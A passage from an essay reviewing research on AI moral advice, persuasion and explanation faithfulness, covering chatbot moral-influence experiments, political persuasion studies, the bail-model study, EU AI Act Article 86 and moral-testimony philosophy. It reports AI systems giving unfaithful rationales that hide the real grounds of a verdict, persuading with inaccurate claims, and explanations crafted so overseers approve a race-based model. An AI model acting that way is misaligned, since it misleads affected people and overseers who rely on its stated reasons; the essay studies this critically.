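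People also heard the same voice 18 times, whereas participants in the bridge experiment read a single piece of advice. An adviser that keeps citing ethics can build a reputation over a session. Reasons raised people's opinion of the adviser in the earlier experiments too, and over a long series that better opinion might begin to affect their judgments.

Citing the principles may have had no effect of its own. The version that cited them was also longer and gave ordinary reasons. For example, "option B preserves more lives" is an argument even without "from the perspective of harm minimization". No group heard the same reasons without the ethical vocabulary, and none heard a principle that didn't fit. The experiment is therefore a small test of reasons that mentioned principles, and it can't isolate the effect of naming one.

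### Twenty conversations with a utilitarian

A principle might matter more when an AI applies it consistently. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one GPT-4o chatbot to reason as a deontologist and another as a utilitarian, favouring whatever produced the most good overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, exchanging about 2.5 messages per dilemma on average, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone once more.

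To measure people's moral outlook, the researchers used a method by the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. Half the dilemmas describe a harmful act that does a lot of good, such as killing one person to save many. The other half describe a similar act that does too little good to justify it, so both outlooks reject it. From the share of acts that a person rejects in each half, the method calculates two scores:

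utilitarian score (U) = share rejected when the act does little good − share rejected when it does a lot

deontological score (D) = share rejected when the act does a lot of good ÷ (1 − U)

The deontological chatbot raised its users' average deontological score from −0.23 to 0.60, on a standardised scale where one unit is about a standard deviation. The utilitarian chatbot raised its users' average utilitarian score from −0.24 to 0.60. Two weeks later the scores were 0.37 and 0.44 respectively, so roughly 70% to 80% of each shift had lasted. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that used no chatbot and again found large shifts towards each chatbot's outlook.

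Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the chatbots' principles. However, the same results would appear if people had ignored the principles and copied some of the verdicts. Imagine a woman who rejects 90% of the acts that do little good and 50% of those that do a lot. Now let her copy a chatbot's verdict on half of the dilemmas in each set and judge the others as before:

| | Rejected when the act does little good | Rejected when it does a lot | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
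|---|---|---|---|---|
| On her own | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Copying the utilitarian chatbot | 95% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Copying the deontological chatbot | 95% | 75% | 0.20 | 0.94 |

A participant who copies the utilitarian chatbot's answers will raise her utilitarian score and leave her deontological score unchanged. If she copies the deontological chatbot, her deontological score will rise and her utilitarian score will fall. This pattern appeared in both experiments, though in the first the fall in the utilitarian score was small enough to be chance. Copying alone could explain the shifts, so they don't show that anyone adopted a principle.

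The shifts that lasted two weeks are harder to explain by copying, since people no longer had the chatbot. But they were judging the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with it, so they may have remembered their earlier answers or stuck with them. New dilemmas in the final round would have shown whether people had learned a principle or only settled on verdicts for those 20 cases.

In the second experiment, people rated 11 policy proposals that the chatbots had never mentioned, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and a ban on private guns. People with higher deontological scores tended to support the proposals less. The researchers estimate that the deontological chatbot lowered support for ten of them by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They had expected this because they reasoned that people who think in terms of rules prefer not to act when an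 action might be wrong. But the estimate is an *indirect effect*, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on the score by the statistical link between the score and the policy ratings. Only the chatbot was randomly assigned, so the link may partly reflect other differences between high and low scorers. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any proposal.

In these experiments, an AI with a consistent moral outlook changed people's judgments for at least two weeks. No chatbot gave the same verdicts without the principles, so the experiments can't show what the principles contributed.

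### The referee and the legislator

Evidence on whether people prefer an AI that applies rules comes from research on shopping. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to imagine a company that had appointed an AI to check that it met ethical standards, for example in its factories, and others to imagine one that had given the job to an executive. The descriptions were otherwise nearly identical, and in both the company stood to gain financially if its standards slipped.

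On a seven-point scale, people were 0.3 to 0.5 points more willing to buy running shoes, T-shirts and milk from the company with the AI checker. In a study about a bank, the AI scored a full point higher on a broader rating. Participants in that study also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.0 against 4.4), which the researchers consider the main explanation.

The researchers tested this explanation directly in another study, and the result did not support it. They told half the participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money ahead of ethics. If suspicion of human motives gave the AI its advantage, the advantage should have shrunk once both had the same bad record. Willingness to buy fell by about 1.35 points for both, and the AI stayed 0.3 points ahead. The researchers suggest that people deeply believe humans are more self-interested than AI, and participants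 did still rate the human's motives as worse. The test is therefore inconclusive, and people may have favoured the AI for some other reason.

The last study is the most relevant here because it compared applying rules with making them. Its 302 participants read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. In one version, the company had adopted outside standards and needed somebody to enforce them. In the other, it needed somebody to work out what the standards should be. Participants rated which would lead to more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (a human) to 100 (an AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing the rules and 34.5 for making them.

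People minded an AI less when it enforced someone else's rules, but even then they didn't prefer it to a human. The average of 46.9 is within the margin of error of 50, which would mean no preference. In the earlier studies, the human was an executive of the firm, and most of those studies told participants that executives' pay depended on profits. The AI may have looked good only by comparison with someone who had a bonus at stake.

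An AI that cites a principle could exploit this difference by making its own decision look like enforcement of a rule. When the ventilator model writes that triage policy gives the ventilator to whoever arrived first, the nurse may feel that the hospital has decided and the AI has only looked up the answer. Nobody has tested whether citing a rule has this effect. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies received no verdicts, and the scenarios told them the AI's role, so they didn't have to infer it from the AI's justifications.

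### Sounding like an ethicist

People credit language models with moral expertise. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. They rated the two equally on nuance.

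Such ratings apply to whole replies, which differ in many ways besides the principles they mention. An earlier study of the same kind, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), found that 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the model's style. One way to check is to make the styles more alike, as the pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to do by showing GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing before asking for its advice. A similar control for ethical vocabulary would show whether naming principles helps make a model seem expert.

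The choice of principle also matters. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trust an adviser less when it gives typically utilitarian advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reported that participants trusted both human and AI advisers more if they kept to moral rules, especially when the advice involved harming somebody directly. People also expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. An AI that justifies its verdict on utilitarian grounds might therefore lose trust by naming its principle, particularly since this would confirm what people already expected.

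Some evidence points the other way. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot in severe dilemmas, particularly when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. But people can regard a chatbot as capable of moral action without trusting its advice.

Utilitarian advice can influence people even when they distrust utilitarian advisers. Lyu and colleagues' utilitarian chatbot shifted users' judgments about as much as their deontological one, and most people in the bridge experiment approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it. Wolff, by contrast, found that advice to respect a moral rule influenced people but advice to choose the best outcome didn't. As with reasons in general, people's ratings are a poor guide to how advice affects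 their judgments.

Madur found that the moral principle cited for a verdict can change while the verdict stays the same. If readers trust a verdict more because it cites a duty rather than a calculation, part of their trust depends on that changeable label.

### Footnotes to nowhere

The closest evidence on principles that don't fit a verdict comes from a study of irrelevant source links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no links to sources, one link, or five. Some participants got relevant search results as links, and others got random ones from other people's questions. The links appeared as small numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the address.

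Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without links, 8.10 for those with one link, and 8.17 for those with five. The analysis doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Links raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points, but random links lowered it by 0.27 compared with relevant ones, so answers with random links scored only about 0.13 points higher than those with none. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.2, and it is probably wider because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent. Random links may have raised trust slightly or not at all.

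The researchers directly compared random links with no links only once, and they included only answers whose random links people had checked. Those answers scored 7.55, no better than answers without links. This is the wrong group for testing whether an irrelevant link can raise scores just by being there, since that effect should be strongest among people who don't check. People checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

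Readers may check principles even less often than they check links. A reader can tell that a gardening link doesn't support an answer about tax just by hovering over it. But to see that an AI has misused the doctrine of double effect, she has to know what the doctrine permits, and nothing in the answer prompts her to find out.

### Attaching the wrong principle

Two of the dilemmas in Venerina and colleagues' set would suit the missing experiment. In both, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a jammed window. When Roma breaks his, the blow will knock a man off the windowsill outside to his death. Petya can break his only by pushing a man through it. Double effect may permit Roma's act because the death is a side effect, but it forbids Petya's because the death is the means of saving the children. The same sentence, "Under the principle of double effect, he may break the window",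 would therefore apply the doctrine fairly in Roma's case and misapply it in Petya's.

To find out whether a misused principle makes a verdict more persuasive, researchers would need to give randomly chosen groups these versions of the same advice about Petya:

- the bare verdict;
- the verdict with filler of the same length;
- the verdict with a plain reason that names no principle, such as the number of children saved;
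- the verdict with a principle that supports it, such as choosing the act that saves most lives;
- the verdict with double effect, which doesn't support it.

The experiment would also need a group that gets no advice, and some participants should get the opposite verdict, supported by a misapplied principle. If double effect persuades people more than filler does, they are responding to its name, since the principle doesn't support the verdict. If it persuades them as much as the fitting principle does, they aren't checking whether the principle fits. To separate the effect of sounding expert from the effect of seeming to follow a rule, the researchers could repeat the comparison with an invented hospital policy, which shows no learning but implies that somebody else made the decision.

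Such an experiment would need far more people than the 41 or so in each of the Moscow groups. Detecting a difference of seven percentage points in how often people follow the advice would take roughly 800 people per version if each judged one dilemma. The researchers should also ask participants afterwards to explain the principle in their own words. Citing double effect ought to backfire among those who can, since understanding the principle gives them a reason to reject the advice.

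A misused principle is easier to detect than an unfaithful one, because an informed reader can see that it doesn't fit the case. If people accept principles that plainly don't fit, they are unlikely to question one that fits but played no part in the verdict.

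## What do misleading reasons do to trust in policy and official decisions?

In the dilemmas so far, readers were free to ignore the AI's verdict. A citizen is also free to ignore a chatbot that argues for a policy, such as closing a city centre to cars. But if an authority uses an AI to decide her own case under a policy, such as whether she gets a visa, the decision binds her whether or not the reasons convince her.

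A person can judge a chatbot's argument about traffic on its merits, whatever led the chatbot to make it, so the main danger is that its facts are false. If she is refused a visa, the main danger is that the letter hides the real reason, which is what she would need to challenge.

### Arguing for a policy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to take and randomly assigned how it should argue. They then compared participants' agreement with that side, rated on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

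Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of the eight strategies. Reframing the issue in moral terms was less persuasive than the basic instruction, but it is a different technique from citing a principle to support a verdict.

The fact-heavy conversations were also less accurate. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

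The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up its facts, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. That change is too small to be a strong test, but false claims also didn't predict persuasion across all the conditions once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and a model making that many claims may soon run short of true ones.

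In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than that.

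That advantage disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of human messages. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the effect, because the limit also changed the length and pace of the messages. But it is the pattern we would expect if readers took many reasons as a sign of a strong case.

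People barely noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

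Arguments seem to matter more on policy questions than in the bridge and laptop experiments, where a bare recommendation worked about as well as one with reasons. Neither of the policy studies tested a bare recommendation, though, so the results don't directly conflict. Policy questions depend on facts that most people don't know, such as what a measure would cost, whereas everyone who reads the bridge dilemma knows that five lives are at stake. A chatbot can also answer objections. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it.

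Both studies measured persuasion, not faithfulness. The researchers assigned each model a side, so its arguments could not report how it had reached that position. The arguments still persuaded people, so reasons need not have produced a position in order to win people over to it. The studies can't show whether a model's real reasons would persuade people less, because participants never read any. They also can't show how people would react to learning that the chatbot had been assigned its position.

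### A bail model that used race

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), the best-known experiment on misleading reasons for official decisions, studied bail. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial, based on whether the defendant seems likely to flee or commit another crime. The study used records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record listed 37 features and whether the person later fled or reoffended.

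They first asked 47 law students who knew something about bail which features a model should use. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out, while previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court topped the list to include.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. One of its rules marked a Black man who did not pay rent as risky. The model correctly predicted the outcome for 83% of defendants who were not in its training data.

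Finally, Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a program that searches for a short list of if-then rules that imitates the model's decisions. They could require the list to include some features and exclude others. When they excluded race and gender and included the students' preferred features, one of the resulting rules classed a person as risky if they faced a felony charge, had missed a court date before, and had at least one earlier arrest. The full list matched the model's decisions in 98.2% of test cases. They call this figure *fidelity*. The word is easily confused with faithfulness, but a list can have high fidelity without giving any of the model's reasons.

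### The right answers for the wrong reasons

It may seem odd that rules without race could imitate a model that depends on it. The explanation is that other features carry much of the same information. An invented county with 1,000 defendants, half of them Black and half white, shows how this works:

1. The model marks every Black defendant as risky and every white defendant as safe.
2. Police in this county have long jailed Black residents for conduct they overlook in white ones. As a result, 480 of the 500 Black defendants have been in jail before, compared with 20 of the 500 white defendants.
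3. Somebody looks for a rule that imitates the model without mentioning race, and tries "risky if jailed before". It agrees with the model on 480 Black defendants and 480 white ones, so its fidelity is 96%.
4. A judge compares the rule with the model's verdicts, finds that they nearly always agree, and concludes that the model goes by jail records.
5. A tester now changes a defendant's race and leaves the jail record alone. The model's verdict changes, although the rule predicts that it won't.

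The judge's comparison can't expose the rule because it uses only actual defendants, and in this county race and jail records nearly always go together. The tester exposes it by changing one without the other, as the basic test for unfaithful rationales does.

If two features *always* go together, a rule that uses one of them imitates a model that uses the other perfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple example and then ask how much overlap is enough. On their analysis, a respectable-looking explanation that hides the forbidden features can pass whenever

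e + 2r + a ≤ t

The best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the real model in a share *e* of cases, and the best model that doesn't use the forbidden features disagrees with the real one in a share *r*. Restricting the explanation to acceptable features as well adds a further share *a*, and *t* is the most disagreement a reader will tolerate. If *e* is 1%, *r* is 3% and *a* is 1%, the restricted explanation disagrees with the real model in at most 8% of cases, so a reader who tolerates 10% will accept it. The 3% counts twice because the proof goes from the real model to the one without the forbidden features and back again.

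The better the remaining features predict race, the smaller *r* is, and the easier it is to explain a racist model without mentioning race.

### Would you deploy it?

Forty-one of the law students went on to the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

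| What the students saw | Race and gender mentioned | Jail and missed court dates mentioned | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the preferred features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

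Each group had about ten people, so the percentages represent roughly one, one, seven and eight people. The gap between the students who saw race and gender and those who didn't is still far too large to put down to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani also report that the most flattering explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but that multiple depends on a single "yes" among those who saw the real rules.

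The students reasoned sensibly from misleading evidence. They refused a model that used race when they could see that it did, and their later comments confirm that race and gender were the main factors in their decisions. This effect is more serious than those in the moral dilemmas, where people could assess the verdict for themselves. The law students had to approve or reject a whole system, and the explanation was nearly all they had to go on.

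The experiment shows that a misleading explanation can hide a defect that readers would have acted on. It doesn't show that such an explanation raises trust above what people would feel without one, because no group judged the model without an explanation. The explanations also differed in more than faithfulness. The one that mentions all four features is partly unfaithful too, since the model ignored jail records and missed court dates, yet the students rejected it as firmly as they rejected the real rules. They were reacting to what an explanation contained and couldn't tell whether it was true of the model.

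Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, but a language model can give an unfaithful rationale without anyone intending it. GPT-5.2 seems to have done this in the car dilemma, where it cited a principle and then broke it.

The researchers also let the six remaining students question the system, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. A sample of six can't establish much, but the result makes sense, because a student who can ask about race doesn't have to rely on someone else to mention it.

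### The person who gets the letter

The law students stood in for the officials who approve a system. People subject to the system's decisions usually see even less, perhaps a letter with a decision and a paragraph of reasons. Research on how they react mostly starts from *procedural fairness*, the idea that people more readily accept even an unwelcome decision if they think the authority reached it fairly. This acceptance is a large part of what researchers mean by an authority's legitimacy.

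Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two kinds of openness about algorithms, accessibility (outsiders can inspect the algorithm) and explainability (people can get an account of how it decided). One scenario involved a visa denial, where officials have little discretion, and the other involved suspected welfare fraud, where they have more.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* found that explanations raised people's trust in the decisions it studied. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and found the same, according to FORRT's atlas of replications. The atlas classes the replication as mixed because accessibility also mattered this time, which it had not in the original.

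The kind of explanation may hardly matter to trust. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments on algorithms that the police use to make recommendations to citizens. The second, with 1,005 people, tested a *directive* explanation, which tells people what to do to get the outcome they want. Explanations in any form strengthened people's trust and related behaviour. The researchers suggest that citizens respond to a government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation is like.

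If they are right, an unfaithful explanation should raise trust about as much as a faithful one, because it appears to show the same effort. This prediction follows from the result, but the experiments didn't test it. Some of the extra trust may also be deserved, because an authority that gives reasons, rather than a bare refusal, gives people something to check and appeal against.

An appeal against the wrong reason is wasted. Suppose a visa system refuses a woman because of her nationality, but the refusal letter gives her low savings as the reason. She saves for a year, applies again, and is refused again. Directive explanations, which tell people what to change, are the easiest kind to test because people can follow the instructions and see what happens, but she loses a year by testing this one. If the letter also leads her to believe that the procedure was fair, she may not appeal at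 all.

An explanation may affect people who never read it. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, a paper on consumers, found that just believing they could get an explanation gave people a false sense of understanding an algorithm, which could lead them to rely on it without good grounds. The researchers think this happens because access to an explanation makes people feel empowered. A legal right to an explanation might have the same effect on people who never use it, but welfare decisions differ enough from shopping that this would need testing.

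### Does the law require the real reasons?

The European Union has created such a right in Article 86 of its AI Act. It applies to people who are significantly affected by an organisation's decision based on a *high-risk* AI system and who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education, migration, law enforcement and essential public services. The person may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must answer, not the company that built it, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations.

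When this right begins is less clear than it should be. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed part is Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties for those systems. These sections will apply to systems in the fields listed above from 2 December 2027. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states as the reasons for the delay.

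Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it only concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. An authority could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before 2 December 2027. Until a court or regulator decides, it is safer for citizens to count on the later date.

The article doesn't explicitly say that the stated reasons must be the operative ones, but it is hard to read any other way, since the "main elements" of a decision are surely the ones that counted in it. However, it sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful, and the organisation that owes the explanation may have no way to find out. A welfare office that asks a language model to justify a recommendation the model made, and copies the reply into a letter, might unknowingly pass on an unfaithful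 rationale.

An official's involvement complicates matters further. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a benefit because of the applicant's nationality, but cites a gap in her paperwork. The official agrees that the gap is serious and refuses. The paperwork is now the real reason for the official's decision, although it had nothing to do with the model's recommendation. A letter that mentions only the paperwork accurately explains why the official signed, but it omits that the official might never have looked for a gap without the recommendation. This is presumably why the article also covers the AI's role.

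The EU's older data protection regulation, the GDPR, is more explicit. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The court held that the information must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so a plausible explanation that described some other process would not be enough. However, the right does not cover decisions in which an official plays a real part.

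The court also suggested that an adequate explanation might include how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. Changing the data and checking the result is also the basic test for unfaithful rationales. To run this test on a feature such as race, an organisation needs data about race, which European law generally restricts. The Omnibus now allows organisations to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and its recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. An organisation that ran the test on the bail model, changing only the defendants' race, could have found its influence, which the law students could not see.

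## If the stated reasons are good, does it matter that they are not the real ones?

A woman who was refused a visa needs to know the real reason, but a nurse deciding who gets the only ventilator may not. Suppose a language model picks Anna because she is young, but the explanation it generates is that she arrived first. The nurse can still judge for herself whether arriving first should count. If she decides that it should, she has a good argument for Anna, and it isn't obvious that she has lost anything by not knowing what produced the verdict.

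### Learning from a bluffer

Ethan Landes, the philosopher who led the laptop experiments, thinks people can learn even from an adviser who doesn't care about the truth. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (2025), he imagines being bored in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks and, to sound clever, telling his companion that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. She studies the village for a few minutes and sees that he is right, and then he confesses that he was bluffing. She can ignore the confession because she looked for herself. If she had taken his word for it, she would now have no reason to believe the remark.

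Landes thinks language models have no concern for whether what they produce is true. But he thinks people can still use them responsibly for matters within their "epistemic reach", meaning things they could find out for themselves with enough effort. A friend's claim to have slept only three hours is out of reach, because nobody else can check it. Landes counts computer code as within reach because you can run it, and moral arguments because a reader can test them with her own reasoning.

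Landes and colleagues apply the idea to moral advice. Their example is a friend who tells you not to buy a mountain bike because you would use it only for a flat, paved ride to work. You can judge that reason without trusting the friend's taste in bikes. They argue that when a reader weighs reasons like this, it doesn't matter that the model is indifferent to truth, because any change of mind rests on her own judgment.

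This defence covers only part of a rationale. The nurse can assess "Anna came in first, and first come, first served is fair", which is about the patients. But "I chose Anna because she came in first" is a claim about the model, and moral reflection will not show the nurse that it is false. The explanations shown to the law students in the bail study were also claims about the model.

The defence also assumes that the reader is influenced only by the reasons, but in the laptop study most of the influence seemed to come from the bare recommendation. Once the nurse gives weight to the recommendation itself, what produced the verdict matters again.

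### Google Morals

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should take another's word on a moral question. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions, such as whether to eat a steak, the way a map app gives directions. He relies on his map app without embarrassment but thinks there is something wrong with relying on the moral one, even if its answers are correct.

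By deference he means forming a belief, and continuing to hold it, because somebody else believes it, so advice that merely gets you thinking doesn't count. He allows that deference is often the right thing to do, such as in an emergency or for young children, but claims that it would usually have been better to reach the same belief without it.

Howell's objection to moral deference applies even when the adviser is honest. He imagines a brain scanner that reveals what an adviser really believes, which would rule out lies, and finds it just as odd to adopt a moral belief from the scan. In another of his cases, a man with amnesia learns that he used to think abortion wrong. Nobody is deceiving him, yet it seems wrong for him simply to take up the belief again. If Howell is right, deferring to a model would not be respectable even if its rationale were perfectly faithful. A reader who doesn't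 defer avoids this problem, even if the rationale is unfaithful.

One reason against trusting moral testimony that Alison Hills (2013) discusses is that people should try to gain and use moral *understanding*. On Jones and Schroeter's (2014) summary of her view, testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding, which people need to act for the reasons that justify what they do. Hills (2019) separates transmission, in which a learner gets second-hand knowledge by taking somebody's word, from propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. A nurse who grasps the argument about the queue could gain first-hand knowledge even from a model that actually decided by age.

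Other philosophers think the critics go too far. Sliwa (2017), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral testimony does not deserve its bad name, and Jones and Schroeter defend the idea that testimony can pass on moral reasons as well as verdicts. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), grants that understanding is better than bare knowledge and that testimony gives us knowledge at best, but denies that we would therefore do better to ignore *reliable* testimony. This seems right, since a nurse who has no time to work the question out is better off with a reliable verdict than with none.

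But she then needs some way of knowing that the adviser is reliable, and she can't look up the right answer in the ventilator case. Howell considers the difficulty that checking a moral adviser's record requires already knowing the right answers, and replies that you can check it on questions you are sure of and then trust it on others. The other obvious evidence is the adviser's stated reasons, but if they are unfaithful, they don't show how it reached its verdict. So people who think moral deference is acceptable have more reason to worry about unfaithful rationales than Hills does.

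In one of Howell's examples, a believer asks her priest whether to lie to her parents when they ask if they were good parents. She and the priest both value honesty and honouring one's parents, but he is better at weighing these values. Howell finds this less troubling than adopting a new value on the priest's word, but that depends on the priest really using her values. Somebody who reads "since honesty matters so much to you" in a chatbot's reply may think the chatbot has expertly applied her own values, when an unfaithful explanation would mean it had applied someone else's.

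### Do judges have to mean what they write?

Lawyers have a similar dispute about judges. A judge may decide a case on one ground and publish another that reads better. David Shapiro, an American law professor, objected to this in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), arguing that the duty to give reasons limits a judge's power only if he believes them. A judge who felt free to write what he didn't believe could decide as he pleased and look for a supporting statute afterwards.

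However, later courts apply the published reasoning, so a sound judgment can serve as a precedent whatever the judge's private motives were. Judges on a panel may also agree on a result for different reasons and sign a text that none of them fully accepts. These points resemble Landes's argument about the Monet. They will not satisfy the losing party, who wanted to know whether the judge had decided her case on the law.

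Shapiro's duty is less demanding than faithfulness because it concerns what judges believe. A judge who sincerely thinks that a statute decided the case, when his dislike of the defendant did, is candid but mistaken. It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model, but the point about power still applies. If a model can generate a respectable rationale for any verdict, requiring it to give reasons does not limit its verdicts.

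Nobody expects a barrister to believe her own arguments, and this does little harm because another barrister answers her and a judge decides. A model's post-hoc rationale is closer to a barrister's speech than to a judgment, because the side is chosen before the arguments. But the reply looks like a judgment, with a verdict and the grounds for it, and the nurse has nobody to argue the other side.

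### A good case for either patient

If a model can argue equally well for Anna and for Bernard, the nurse learns very little from a good argument for Anna about whether the model chose correctly, and we can use probability theory to show how little.

Suppose the nurse expects the model to be right in 60 out of 100 cases like this one. (For "right", read the verdict she would reach herself with all the facts and plenty of time.) Its rationales convince her for 90% of the right verdicts. What she should conclude from a convincing rationale depends on how often the wrong verdicts come with one too:

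| Share of wrong verdicts with a convincing rationale | Convincing and right | Convincing and wrong | Chance that a convincingly argued verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 54 | 34 | 54 ÷ 88 = 61% |
| 30% | 54 | 12 | 54 ÷ 66 = 82% |

With the model in the top row, a convincing rationale should raise her confidence only from 60% to 61%. An unconvincing rationale is more informative. It comes with 6 of the 60 right verdicts and 6 of the 40 wrong ones, so her confidence should fall to 50%. This may partly explain why absurd reasons put people off in the laptop study while good ones added so little.

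Faithfulness matters here because it would lower the 85% share of wrong verdicts that come with convincing rationales. Suppose the model reached 20 of its 40 wrong verdicts on a ground that the nurse would reject at once, such as the patient's wealth. A faithful rationale would include that ground, and she would not be convinced. If 85% of the other 20 still came with convincing rationales, she would be convinced by 17 wrong verdicts and 54 right ones, so a convincingly argued verdict would be right 76% of the time. The gain would be smaller if some of the right verdicts also rested on bad grounds, since faithful rationales would have to include those grounds too.

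These percentages are invented, so the question is how well real models argue for verdicts that are wrong or that they did not choose. In an early study, *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 questions with the correct answers and had it explain them. Its explanations were competitive even on questions it had got wrong. GPT-3 could therefore explain answers it would not have given, but the study doesn't show that it could defend wrong ones, because all the answers it was given were correct.

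In the same study, all three raters accepted GPT-3's explanation for 46% of the common-sense questions when the model had one attempt. When it had five, at least one explanation satisfied all three raters for 80% of the questions. Someone can therefore make the same verdict look better supported by generating several explanations and showing only the best one. The raters' approval also correlated more with an explanation's grammar (0.31) than with its factual accuracy (0.17) or whether it told them anything new (0.05), though these correlations are all weak and the raters often disagreed with one another.

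Newer models can write arguments for both sides of a moral question on request. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote arguments for both options in everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. GPT-5.5's argument for the party was that being there shows you care about your friend, and its argument for staying home was that caring about a friend includes not overextending yourself. But the researchers had deliberately picked dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so one would expect good arguments on both sides.

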